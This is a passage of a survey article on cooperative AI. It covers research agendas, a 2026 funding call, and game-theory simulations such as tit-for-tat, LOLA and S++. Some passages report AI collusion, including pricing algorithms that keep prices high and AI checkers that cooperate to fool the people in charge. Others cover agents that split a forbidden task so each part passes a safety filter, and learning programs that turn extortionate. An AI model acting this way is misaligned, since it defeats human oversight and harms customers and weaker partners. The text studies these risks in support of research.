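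More insight can make cooperation harder. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, players defect from the start only if they can reason about each other all the way back from the end. Players who see fewer steps ahead may keep cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues also cite experiments in which people gave more to a common pot when they had to decide quickly.

### Communication

A self-driving car should recognise a police officer's wave as permission to enter a junction. If it stops in a narrow car park because another car is about to pull out, it should be able to tell the drivers behind it why. If it sees debris on the road, it should warn the cars behind it fast enough for them to brake. It may also have to travel in a close convoy with cars of another make, whose software may use different signals. In all these cases, communication succeeds if the message reaches the other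 party in time and leads to an action that helps both.

Communication needs common ground, the background knowledge that lets a listener interpret a message. Scuba divers use a few hand signs with exact meanings because a misunderstanding could kill them. American Sign Language is more ambiguous but far more flexible, which suits open-ended conversation. Signs like the divers' are enough for a debris warning, but negotiation needs something closer to a full language. Programs can invent their own codes in training, which may work between two machines but be useless to a pedestrian. According to Dafoe and colleagues, these codes typically lack basic features of human language, such as building new meanings out of reusable parts.

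Communication delay matters too. A signal takes three to 23 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so NASA's engineers give their rover general guidance and let it steer itself.

When interests conflict, a machine must also judge whether to believe what it is told. In the game of Chicken, a driver who hears "I'm not swerving" may pretend not to have heard. One way to make a claim credible is a costly signal, an action too hard to fake, such as earning a good grade on a gruelling course. Cryptography can also help by letting people share information for one narrow purpose. For example, medical researchers could learn from many patients' records without seeing them.

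### Commitment

A driver who wants to cross a busy lane has to convince another driver that the crossing car will not stay there. Dafoe and colleagues give a similar case in a car park, where a driver waiting for a space is blocking the cars behind. The waiting driver would let the others pass if they could commit to not taking the space. Better information won't help, because everyone already knows that the others would be tempted to take it.

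Agents that can't otherwise make credible promises need a commitment device. A soft device changes what the promiser will want to do, for example by adding a penalty for breaking the promise. A hard device removes the option of breaking the promise, as when an invading army burns its boats so that it can't retreat.

The form of the promise also matters. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, if Anna binds herself to cooperate whatever Ben does, he earns 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating, so her commitment makes her easy to exploit. If she binds herself to cooperate only if he does, he earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and the dilemma disappears. In Chicken, an unconditional commitment is enough, because swerving is the best response to a driver who visibly cannot swerve, but if both drivers commit this way, they crash.

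Conditional promises are usually harder to arrange because they bind people to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. Some American states have managed one in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which each state commits to giving its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same.

For cars, Dafoe and colleagues suggest tamper-proof sensor recordings, which could provide evidence after an accident and might also show who had broken a bargain. Other ways to support commitments include contracts, trusted third parties and reputation, which a driver would lose by cheating. Researchers have since measured how contracts and reputation affect cooperation between language models. Even an honest car can't change lanes if nobody believes it, so its commitment succeeds when the other driver believes its promise, makes room, and then sees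 it move on.

### Institutions

An institution here is any set of rules that shapes how people deal with each other. It may be a formal law, a norm that people enforce by disapproving of those who break it, or a convention such as driving on the left. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether AI could help work out the best charge for driving on congested roads. They also ask whether a navigation app could find a set of routes that leaves drivers better off and that they would still choose to follow.

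A simple case shows why both conditions matter. Suppose 60 commuters can each take a bridge or a ring road. The ring road always takes 60 minutes, and the bridge takes one minute for every car on it. If everyone takes the bridge, they all need 60 minutes and nobody gains by switching. If only 30 took it, they would cross in 30 minutes while the rest still needed 60, and the average trip would fall to 45 minutes. But an app that simply told half the drivers to take the ring road would fail, because they would ignore it and take the bridge.

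A toll that commuters consider as bad as losing 30 minutes would keep 30 of them off the bridge. The toll alone would make nobody better off, because those on the bridge would lose 30 minutes and the toll, and the others would still lose 60 minutes. Commuters would gain only if the authority shared out the revenue, which is worth 15 minutes to each of them. Each commuter's loss would then fall from the equivalent of 60 minutes to 45.

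People value their time differently, and they may misstate how much if the answer affects what they pay. Economists who work on mechanism design look for rules under which people do best by answering honestly, and Dafoe and colleagues note that researchers have begun to use machine learning to design auctions with this property. They also point out that a voting or pricing system optimised by a machine may produce better results than a simple one but be much harder to understand, and that people may trust simple elections partly because they can see how they work.

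### Exclusion and coercion

The 2020 paper includes warnings about its own programme, since better cooperation helps those who take part but may harm others. Criminals benefit from reliable reputation systems on hidden websites, and sellers who cooperate on prices overcharge their customers. Cars of one make might coordinate well with each other but never let other makes into the lane.

Cooperative skills can also be used for coercion, or getting something from others through threats or force. Knowing what people want helps a machine find a fair bargain, but it also reveals their weaknesses. A device that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. Researchers cannot simply remove the coercive part, because cooperation often depends on punishment. A contract, for example, works partly because each side agrees to a penalty for breaking it.

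Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless propose that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill will usually do more good than harm. They argue first that cooperation benefits its participants by definition, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller. Their second argument is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, as when two chess players train equally hard, while gains in cooperative skill add up. Third, they point to history, in which larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones. All three arguments are weaker if only a few people have the best machines. The first also largely assumes that the harm to outsiders will be smaller than the benefit to participants, but a price-fixing agreement can easily cost customers more than it earns the sellers.

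Some techniques may favour cooperation more than others. People can ignore cheap talk that doesn't help them, and a contract needs the consent of everyone it binds. One-sided commitment devices are more dangerous because they can be used to make threats without anyone else's consent.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, starts from what can go wrong instead of what machines should be able to do. It classifies failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

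| Failure | The agents' goals | Do people want cooperation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same, or nearly | Yes | Two cars pull over to opposite sides and block an ambulance |
| Conflict | Partly different | Yes | Assistants book every table in town and cancel most of them later |
| Collusion | Usually partly different, sometimes the same | No | Pricing programs keep prices high |

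To demonstrate miscoordination, the team trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The training practically guaranteed a clash, so the result is weak evidence of how often real cars would fail. But it shows that two programs with the same goal can get in each other's way even when each follows a good rule.

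Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" unusually broadly, for any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is not Pareto optimal, meaning that someone could have done better without anyone else doing worse. That includes wars and lawsuits, but also fishing a lake until it is empty.

On collusion, Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two stations and by 9 per cent across markets with competition. They take this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude, though higher margins are only indirect evidence of how the programs set their prices. Collusion also threatens safety methods in which one AI system checks another's work, because the check is worthless if the two cooperate to fool the people in charge.

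The 2020 agenda treated harmful cooperation as a possible side effect of success, while the new scheme treats it as one of the main failures. This matters when researchers choose what to build, because improving how programs exchange messages could both prevent miscoordination and make collusion easier.

### What the 2026 funding call asks for

In 2026, five organisations offered money for this kind of research: the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers grants of up to $300,000 for exploratory work and up to $1 million for larger projects, lasting one or two years. Applications closed on 8 August, with decisions due in the autumn. Companies may join a project but not lead it, and the funders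 favour problems that commercial interests are unlikely to solve.

The research agenda, which Schmidt Sciences published under the same title, concerns large numbers of AI agents that belong to different owners. It has four parts:

- **Testbeds.** Researchers should build safe, repeatable simulations in which agents based on the most advanced models interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memory and budgets. They should also establish when to trust the results outside the simulation.
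- **The science of agent networks.** Teams should find out how the traits of single agents shape the behaviour of a group, and whether that behaviour changes abruptly as the group grows. They should test for dangers that no agent poses alone, such as splitting a forbidden task into parts that each pass a safety filter.
- **Infrastructure.** The funders want researchers to test and strengthen existing systems for identity, reputation and commitment. An identity system has to cope with agents that their owners can copy, alter or merge. One possible commitment device is a sub-agent whose code the other side can inspect before making a deal.
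- **Oversight and control.** Projects might detect secret coordination, trace a failure back to the agent that caused it, or limit how quickly agents can act when a network becomes unstable.

The call keeps communication, commitment and institutions from the 2020 programme. It puts less emphasis on understanding people, who appear mainly as owners and overseers of agents. It has little to offer a team that wants to teach a car to read a pedestrian's intentions.

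### Whether aligning each system with its user is enough

In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue what the people responsible for it intend. Dafoe and colleagues argue that separate research on cooperation would be needed even if every machine faithfully served its user. They describe alignment as a "vertical" problem between a person and that person's machine, and cooperation as a "horizontal" problem between people with different interests. For example, two self-driving cars that serve their passengers perfectly still have to settle who goes first. Hammond and colleagues agree that aligned agents can come into conflict if their users' interests diverge.

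The prisoner's dilemma supports them. Two programs that each maximise their owner's points will both defect and earn 1 point each, even though both follow their instructions correctly. The argument would fail only if the owners also cared about each other's results, but then the points in the table would not reflect what they want.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument about AI whose designers treat the world as a fixed source of feedback, in which nobody adapts to what the system does. They call such AI "solipsistic". They imagine competing reservation programs in San Francisco that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables even though every program has done its job.

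They also answer an objection they trace to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that one well-aligned system would be safer than a crowd of systems that might collude or race each other. They reply that a single system would still have to deal with people, institutions and other programs once it was in use, and that there would be no backup if its alignment were slightly wrong. This reply is convincing for a system that is one party among many, but less so for one powerful enough to disregard everyone's reactions. Trivedi and colleagues address that possibility by arguing that people resist or abandon arrangements they had no say in.

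Shah sees the two fields as partly complementary. In the Alignment Newsletter, he suggests that a system that is better at cooperating with people should also be easier to align with its user.

### Whether more capable systems will cooperate anyway

Trivedi and colleagues reject the idea that cooperation will arrive with greater capability, as better reasoning and coding have. Their argument begins with the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. In training, this probability stays the same whatever strategy the program learns. Once people and other programs respond to a strategy $\pi$, the probability changes to

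$$P_\pi(s' \mid s, a) \ne P(s' \mid s, a).$$

A hiring program, for example, may learn which features of a CV indicate a good employee. Applicants then add those features to their CVs, and the features stop being informative. Others have more reason to change a pattern when a program relies on it more heavily.

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that even a more capable program could predict these reactions, because it would have no data on a world that already contained it, people who expect it to predict them may change their behaviour as a result, and the possible combinations of reactions are too numerous to model. These limits are real, but people face them too and often cooperate. The argument is therefore better evidence that prediction alone is insufficient than that a capable machine could not learn to cooperate.

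Another objection is that competition will weed out uncooperative systems, since users will abandon them and regulators will ban them. Trivedi and colleagues accept that this can happen when partners meet repeatedly, recognise each other and can punish bad conduct before it does much damage. But AI agents often deal with each other anonymously, and an owner can retrain an agent or relaunch it under another name. The threat of future punishment, which sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, therefore has little effect on an agent that can return unrecognised.

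In response to people who would wait for evidence of serious harm, the same paper cites political polarisation from recommendation systems, pricing algorithms that learned to charge more than competitive prices, and the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. It adds that by the time harm is undeniable, the technology may be too entrenched to change easily. These cases show that programs can do damage together while each pursues its own target. But most involve much simpler software than a superintelligence, so they are weak evidence of how one would behave.

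The paper defines cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. No system, however capable, can do that alone, so part of the paper's conclusion also follows from this definition.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' own goals work against the result people want. The decline in miscoordination may also take time, since the AI developer Anthropic reports that coordination becomes much harder when agents depend on one another's work.

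Shah accepted the aims of the *Nature* comment but doubted its preferred method, training several learning programs together by reinforcement learning. He thought it might be better to train a large language model first and then use human judgments to make it cooperative. On this view, general capability could make cooperation much easier to teach, though it would not produce cooperation by itself.

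### Whether cooperative AI is a distinct field

Researchers studied cooperation between programs long before 2020. Dafoe and colleagues credit Sarit Kraus, a computer scientist who argued in 1997 for research on mixed motives as well as on teams with a single goal. They also concede that their field may look too broad, because it includes negotiating programs, translation software and voting rules.

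Dafoe and colleagues defend treating cooperative AI as its own field by arguing that a field is a bet on which researchers would benefit from talking to each other. Calling it a branch of game theory would miss the point, just as calling biology applied chemistry explains little about biology. They expect a shared vocabulary to help researchers in computer science, economics, biology and political science use each other's results. They also want a precise definition, so that "cooperative" does not become another word for "beneficial" or "trustworthy".

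*Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the field's favourite experiment. It proposes that researchers first establish which properties of agents cause good or bad outcomes when they interact, and then test real systems for those properties. A developer could use such findings to change an agent, and a regulator could use them to write rules. The 2026 funding call lists almost the same task first in its section on agent networks.

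## Simulation: learning programs that meet only other programs

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs that would play it against each other. Each of the fourteen entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier table, so two programs that cooperated throughout would score 600 each, and two that defected throughout would score 200 each.

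Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points per match. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) point out in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that it never outscored a partner. It can't, because it defects only after its partner has. When they ranked the programs by matches won, tit-for-tat came last. But Axelrod had ranked them by total points, so outscoring a partner didn't help a program if both scored badly.

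Axelrod credited the win to four properties. Tit-for-tat is nice (it never defects first), it retaliates, it forgives, and its behaviour is clear enough for a partner to work out. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reports his second tournament, which tit-for-tat also won. The 62 entrants could study the first results, and this time chance decided when each match ended, so no program could plan for the last round.

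### How far tit-for-tat's success depends on the entrants and on mistakes

The top eight programs in the first tournament were all nice and scored about 600 against each other, so their order depended mostly on how they did against less cooperative entries. Against one of these, Downing, tit-for-tat scored 597, while the third-place program scored only 158 and the sixth-place program 200. Axelrod called Downing and another such entry "kingmakers".

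Rapoport and colleagues used the original scores to work out what would have happened under other rules. If only the eight nice programs had competed, tit-for-tat would have tied for last. They also divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of these tournaments, compared with 30 per cent for the original runner-up.

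The runner-up beat tit-for-tat by only 600 to 595, the score that would result if both cooperated for 198 rounds and the runner-up then defected in the last two. Defecting late like this works only if a program knows when the match will end. The recalculation also keeps the same 15 programs, although their programmers might have written different ones for a tournament with a final. The recalculation is good evidence that tit-for-tat's first place was fragile, but it doesn't show that cooperative programs in general did badly, since the top eight still won 99.7 per cent of the recalculated tournaments.

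Tit-for-tat also copes badly with mistakes when it plays a copy of itself. Suppose Anna and Ben both use it and Anna defects once by accident. Ben defects in the next round, while Anna copies his earlier cooperation. They then take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. If every move has the same small chance of going wrong, all four combinations of moves become equally common in the long run, and the average falls to 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing a coin.

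In 1993 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which they found could outperform tit-for-tat. It repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1. When Anna defects by accident, she earns 5 points and defects again, while Ben earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, both switch, and cooperation resumes. But against a partner who always defects, the strategy keeps returning to cooperation and averages only half a point per round.

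### Why programs that learn separately often defect

Axelrod's entrants wrote their strategies by hand. A program that uses reinforcement learning has to discover cooperation for itself, and in most real situations cooperating takes more than one action. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, using two simple video games in which players cooperate or defect through a series of actions. They called such games sequential social dilemmas.

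In Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back after a while. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a time. Hitting a rival brings no direct reward, but removing one leaves all the apples to the player who remains. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture brings a larger reward if both are close by.

Each program learned independently and treated the other as part of its surroundings. It could learn that removing a rival led to more apples, but its learning rule took no account of how its attacks might teach the rival to attack. Independent learning of this kind often leads to defection, but not always. After 40 million steps of training, programs that had learned where apples were scarce or removal lasted long fired often, while those that had learned where apples were plentiful were much more peaceful.

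More capable or more patient programs did not always cooperate more. Larger neural networks made programs more aggressive in Gathering, where aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples. In Wolfpack they made them more cooperative, because hunting together is harder than hunting alone. In both games, programs that gave more weight to future rewards were more likely to defect. In the folk theorem, patience is a condition for cooperation, but the theorem assumes that players know how to punish defection. In Gathering, patience mostly helped a program learn that an attack now would bring more apples later.

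### Rewarding programs for fairness

One way to prevent this is to change what the programs try to maximise. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who had used it to explain why people in experiments often give up money to avoid unequal outcomes. With $N$ players, player $i$ earns $r_i$ but learns from

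$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

The $\alpha$ term penalizes a player for being behind others and the $\beta$ term for being ahead, which the team compares to envy and guilt respectively. Suppose one of five players has 10 points and the rest have 4. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the values that worked best, the leader's 10 counts as 9.7, while everyone else's 4 counts as −3.5. Since the players collect apples at different moments, the programs compared running totals of rewards in which older rewards counted less.

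The team tried this in two games with five players each. In Cleanup, apples stop growing if waste fills a water supply, and anyone who leaves to clean it gives up apples in the meantime. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, but a patch stripped bare never recovers. Players in both games can fine each other, which takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target. Ordinary learners failed to reach good outcomes in either game.

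The guilt term solved Cleanup. Two of the five players regularly cleaned, and the group collected far more apples. The envy term didn't help there, because fining a player who refuses to clean does not make cleaning more rewarding. In Harvest, one envious player out of five was enough to preserve the apples by fining those who took too many, but the fines destroyed a large share of the points.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. This suggests that the penalties help largely because they arrive before the long-term harm does. An ordinary learner has trouble connecting an apple it takes now with a bare field much later, but it can easily learn from an immediate penalty.

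The method still works only if most owners agree to include the guilt term, because programs that have it are easy to exploit. An owner who cares only about points would gain by removing it from their own program while others kept it. Hughes and colleagues also considered rewarding every program for the group's total, but then a program may earn its reward while others do all the work.

### Learning how a partner will learn

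In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) kept each program selfish but changed how it learns. Their method, LOLA, introduced opponent shaping.

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the adjustable numbers that determine two programs' strategies, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the payoffs they can expect. An ordinary learner repeatedly changes its own numbers in the direction that raises its payoff fastest, which mathematicians call the gradient and write as $\nabla$. With a step size $\delta$, the rule is

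$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

This treats $\theta_2$ as fixed. But the partner is learning too, and its next step will be $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, where $\eta$ is the partner's step size. A LOLA program tries to raise the payoff it will get after that step, $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$. If the step is small, this is approximately

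$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

Because $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, the learning rule gains an extra term:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2.$$

The extra term is the product of two quantities: how much the first program would gain if its partner changed, and how far the first program can alter the direction in which its partner learns.

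A small example shows why this favours tit-for-tat. Anna and Ben play a long repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, and Ben cooperates at random in half the rounds. Anna cooperates with probability $a$ if he cooperated in the previous round and with probability $b$ if he defected. Both probabilities start at one half. If she considers only her own payoff, raising either probability slightly reduces her average payoff per round by 0.75 times the increase, so she lowers both and drifts towards constant defection.

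The LOLA term adds Anna's influence on Ben's learning. She gains at a rate of 3.5 as Ben becomes more cooperative. Raising $a$ increases his incentive to cooperate at a rate of 3, and raising $b$ reduces it at a rate of 4. Her total incentive is therefore $-0.75 + 10.5\eta$ to raise $a$ and $-0.75 - 14\eta$ to raise $b$. If $\eta$ is 0.1, these come to 0.3 and −2.15, so she learns to cooperate when Ben has cooperated and defect when he has defected.

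Foerster and colleagues tested the rule in a version of the game in which each player scores −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA programs −1.06. The LOLA programs behaved like tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 20.8 per cent for ordinary learners. When a LOLA program played an ordinary learner, it averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54.

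These results assume that each program can read its partner's internal numbers, which a competitor would be unlikely to reveal. In the Coin Game, two players each earn a point for any coin they pick up, but lose 2 points whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour. LOLA programs with access to each other's numbers picked up their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. This fell to about 60 per cent when they had to estimate the numbers from their partner's behaviour, not far above the 50 per cent expected from taking coins regardless of colour.

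The formula also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA programs meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each program acts as if it could shape the other without adapting in return. *LOQA* (2024) lists several attempts to correct this, including *COLA* and a method that blends LOLA with a more stable rule.

### Extortion and cooperation among learning-aware programs

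*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to read a partner's internal numbers. Its program plays many games in a row with the same partner and has access to the whole history, so it can observe how the partner changes from one game to the next.

It is hard to work out which actions caused those changes. An ordinary learner typically plays a batch of games in parallel and then updates its strategy once, using all of them. A single action in one game therefore has only a small effect on the update, but the update affects every game that follows. The new method credits each action with the later results of the whole batch and adds up these small effects instead of averaging them away.

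Programs trained this way against ordinary learners became extortionate. They made cooperation the partner's best choice while keeping the larger share. When two extortionate programs then trained against each other, both became cooperative, since neither could push the other into an unfair deal.

The learning-aware programs learned to cooperate with each other only in groups that also contained ordinary learners, even though they weren't told which kind of partner they faced. In groups made up only of learning-aware programs, all of them remained stuck in mutual defection. Without ordinary learners, which change quickly enough to make the effect visible, the programs had no way to discover that their conduct influences a partner.

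Meulemans and colleagues use the same idea to explain LOLA. If a LOLA program looks only a few learning steps ahead, the partner it models still resembles another LOLA program, and the two cooperate. If it looks many steps ahead, it models a partner that it can influence much more, and the two try to extort each other.

The method also worked in a two-player version of Cleanup in which players can temporarily freeze each other. Learning-aware programs shared the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less often than programs trained with earlier methods. When paired with ordinary learners, they left more of the cleaning to those learners, who still earned more than when paired with programs trained with earlier methods. A result can therefore be better for both sides and still be unfair, and a high score in such a game does not show how a program will treat a less sophisticated partner.

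### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Most of these programs got their scores playing with partners they had trained with, and a convention learned in self-play may fail with other partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced more than 80 test scenarios to measure how well programs cope with situations they have not met in training. The scenarios cover social dilemmas, reciprocity, sharing resources and dividing up tasks.

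The team used reinforcement learning to produce the other players, which saved much of the work of writing so many tests by hand. A program's partners are part of its environment, so new partners turn a familiar game into a new test. For instance, a program that has learned to clean a river with copies of itself might have to share the river with players who never clean.

When the team tested standard learning algorithms in Melting Pot, it found weaknesses that the algorithms' training scores had not revealed. A program that scores well in self-play may have learned to cooperate, or it may only have adapted to its own habits. Tests with unfamiliar partners can distinguish these cases, but those partners are still programs, with habits from their own training.

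### Machines that cooperate, obey or imitate

The simulations described so far concern how to make a machine cooperate. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, asked whether machines could make people more cooperative. Their simulated people play in groups of five. Each can put 1 point into a pool, which the game multiplies by $r$ and divides equally among all five, including those who contributed nothing.

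If $r$ is 3, each point contributed returns 0.6 to every player. The group gains 2 points, but the contributor loses 0.4, whether or not the other four contribute. A point returns its full value to the contributor only if $r$ is at least 5, so the game is a social dilemma when $r$ is between 1 and 5.

Each simulated person has a probability of contributing. In each generation, those who earn more leave more descendants, with occasional random changes. Hintze and Adami replaced some of each person's neighbours with machines and tried three policies:

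- **Required cooperation.** The machines always contributed. This raised the total amount of cooperation, but only because of the machines' own contributions. The simulated people still began to cooperate at the same value of $r$, since the cost of contributing had not changed.
- **Control by people.** Each person could set how often the neighbouring machines contributed. People evolved to make the machines contribute while contributing nothing themselves. In traffic, this would be like a driver programming other cars to give way, which costs the driver nothing.
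- **Imitation.** The machines contributed with the same probability as the person at the centre of the group. This policy did raise cooperation among the simulated people.

Imitation works because it attaches extra contributions to each person's own choice. If a fraction $\rho$ of the four neighbours are imitators, a person who contributes brings in $4\rho$ further contributions on average. Contributing then pays if

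$$\frac{r(1 + 4\rho)}{5} \ge 1, \quad\text{or}\quad r \ge \frac{5}{1 + 4\rho}.$$

| Share of neighbours that imitate | Smallest $r$ at which contributing pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
| 75% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 |

The simulations closely matched this formula. *npj Complexity* later published the work. According to The Brighter Side's *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*, the researchers ran each condition 100 times and examined behaviour after 10,000 generations. The article's claim that letting people control the machines "backfired" is a little too strong. People used the machines to free-ride, but they began to cooperate at the same value of $r$ as without machines.

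The result for imitation depends on the generous assumption that the machines are given the probability that a person will contribute and match it in the same round without error. A real machine would have to estimate this from past behaviour, which works only if it meets the same people again or has information about their reputation. The model also doesn't specify who would pay for the imitators. Each machine bears the cost of its own contributions, so an owner might prefer one that leaves contributing to others, which is what people chose when they had control.

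### What programs can stand in for

Simulation lets researchers change one part of a situation and leave the rest alone. Hughes and colleagues delayed a program's guilt and saw cooperation collapse, but no laboratory could delay a person's guilt in this way. Meulemans and colleagues removed every ordinary learner from a group and retrained the group from the beginning. Such experiments are strong evidence about why a method works among the programs in the simulation.

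These simulations are much weaker evidence about people. In some experiments, Foerster and colleagues' programs played 4,000 games in parallel between updates, whereas a person may change course after one betrayal. Hintze and Adami's simulated people consist of a single probability, or two when they control machines. They have no norms or emotions, so they can't resent a machine that imitates them or feel ashamed of free-riding on it. The programs in these simulations also had no separate channel for messages, so none had to explain what it was doing. Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms in matches between programs before they tried one on people.

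## Experiment: people and machines with partly conflicting interests

Crandall and colleagues entered their 25 algorithms in a much broader contest than Axelrod's. The algorithms played the 144 distinct two-player, two-move games in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. The team ranked them by six measures. Three concerned payoffs: an algorithm's average across all partners, how often it was the best choice against a particular partner, and how badly it did in its worst pairing. The other three tested whether an algorithm's success depended on which other algorithms took part, as tit-for-tat's had. One was an evolutionary simulation in which successful algorithms spread over 10,000 generations, and two were elimination tournaments.

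S++, a learning program that Crandall published in 2014, came first in 15 of the 18 rankings (six measures at each of three game lengths) and second in the other three. The table compares it with some of the other programs.

| Algorithm | Average over the 18 rankings | Rank by average payoff, 100 rounds | Rank by average payoff, 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bully | 4.8 | 3 | 1 |
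| Generalised tit-for-tat | 15.3 | 11 | 22 |
| Exp3 (minimises regret) | 17.2 | 19 | 11 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 17.6 | 9 | 24 |
| GIGA-WoLF (minimises regret) | 18.1 | 14 | 23 |
| Random moves | 24.4 | 24 | 25 |

Generalised tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift do well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the other games. They also do worse relative to other algorithms in long matches, because they follow the same rule however their partner behaves. The regret-minimising algorithms also ranked low, although the same principle underlies the best poker programs. Bully, which presses its partner to accept the smaller share, tied for the highest average payoff in the longest matches but ranked 20th for its payoff in its worst pairing.

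S++ did not win by being nice in Axelrod's sense. In Chicken, it first tried to bully a copy of itself and turned to fair arrangements when that failed. Against Bully, it learned to give way, which was its best reply. It also taught one of the weaker learning programs to accept being bullied.

An inventor who compares his own program with 24 others has some freedom in choosing the rivals, which could bias the results. S++ stayed at or near the top as the mix of programs changed in the evolutionary simulation and the tournaments, which reduces this concern. However, none of these tests included human partners.

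### Why S++ disappointed with people

In the first study with human participants, the team paired people with S++, with a simpler learning program and with each other. The pairs played four games of at least 50 rounds each. S++ cooperated well with a copy of itself, but S++ and a person reached the Nash bargaining solution in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds.

In their preprint, Crandall and colleagues report that S++ cooperated with people about as often as people cooperated with each other. The low rate of cooperation between S++ and people is therefore weak evidence of a defect in the program. The players in this study couldn't tell each other what they wanted, which makes it hard for two strangers to reach an arrangement, whether or not one of them is a machine. The team's next step was to let them talk.

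### How S++ chooses a strategy

S++ is a program that switches between strategies, which the team calls experts. Before the first round, it computes them from a description of the game. The version that played people had 13 experts.

Ten of these experts come from five possible compromises. To find compromises, S++ looks for the joint plan that maximises a weighted sum of the two players' payoffs,

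$$y = \omega r_1 + (1-\omega) r_2,$$

where $r_1$ is its own payoff, $r_2$ is its partner's, and $\omega$ is a number between 0 and 1. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, $\omega = 0.5$ gives mutual cooperation, with 3 points each. Setting $\omega$ to 0.9 gives 5 points to S++ and none to its partner, and setting it to 0.1 does the reverse. S++ also considers alternating between two of these plans, which produces averages such as 4 and 1.5 or 2.5 each. It leaves out longer cycles because a partner would struggle to recognise them. From the results, it keeps five that range from equal to very lopsided.

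Each compromise then yields two experts. One plays its part and relies on the partner to do the same. The other, a trigger strategy, punishes a partner who departs from the plan until the partner has lost more than it gained. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, one round of retaliation only cancels the gain from a single defection, so the expert punishes for two rounds before returning to the compromise.

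The other three experts are a preventative strategy, a cautious strategy that guarantees the maximin value, and a learning program that finds a good reply to how the partner has been playing.

S++ chooses among them by comparing each expert's potential with an aspiration level. The potential $\rho_j$ of expert $j$ is the highest payoff per round that the expert could be expected to bring. The aspiration level $\alpha$ is the payoff that S++ currently treats as achievable. Only experts that might reach it stay in consideration:

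$$E(t) = \{e_j \in E : \rho_j(t) \ge \alpha(t)\}.$$

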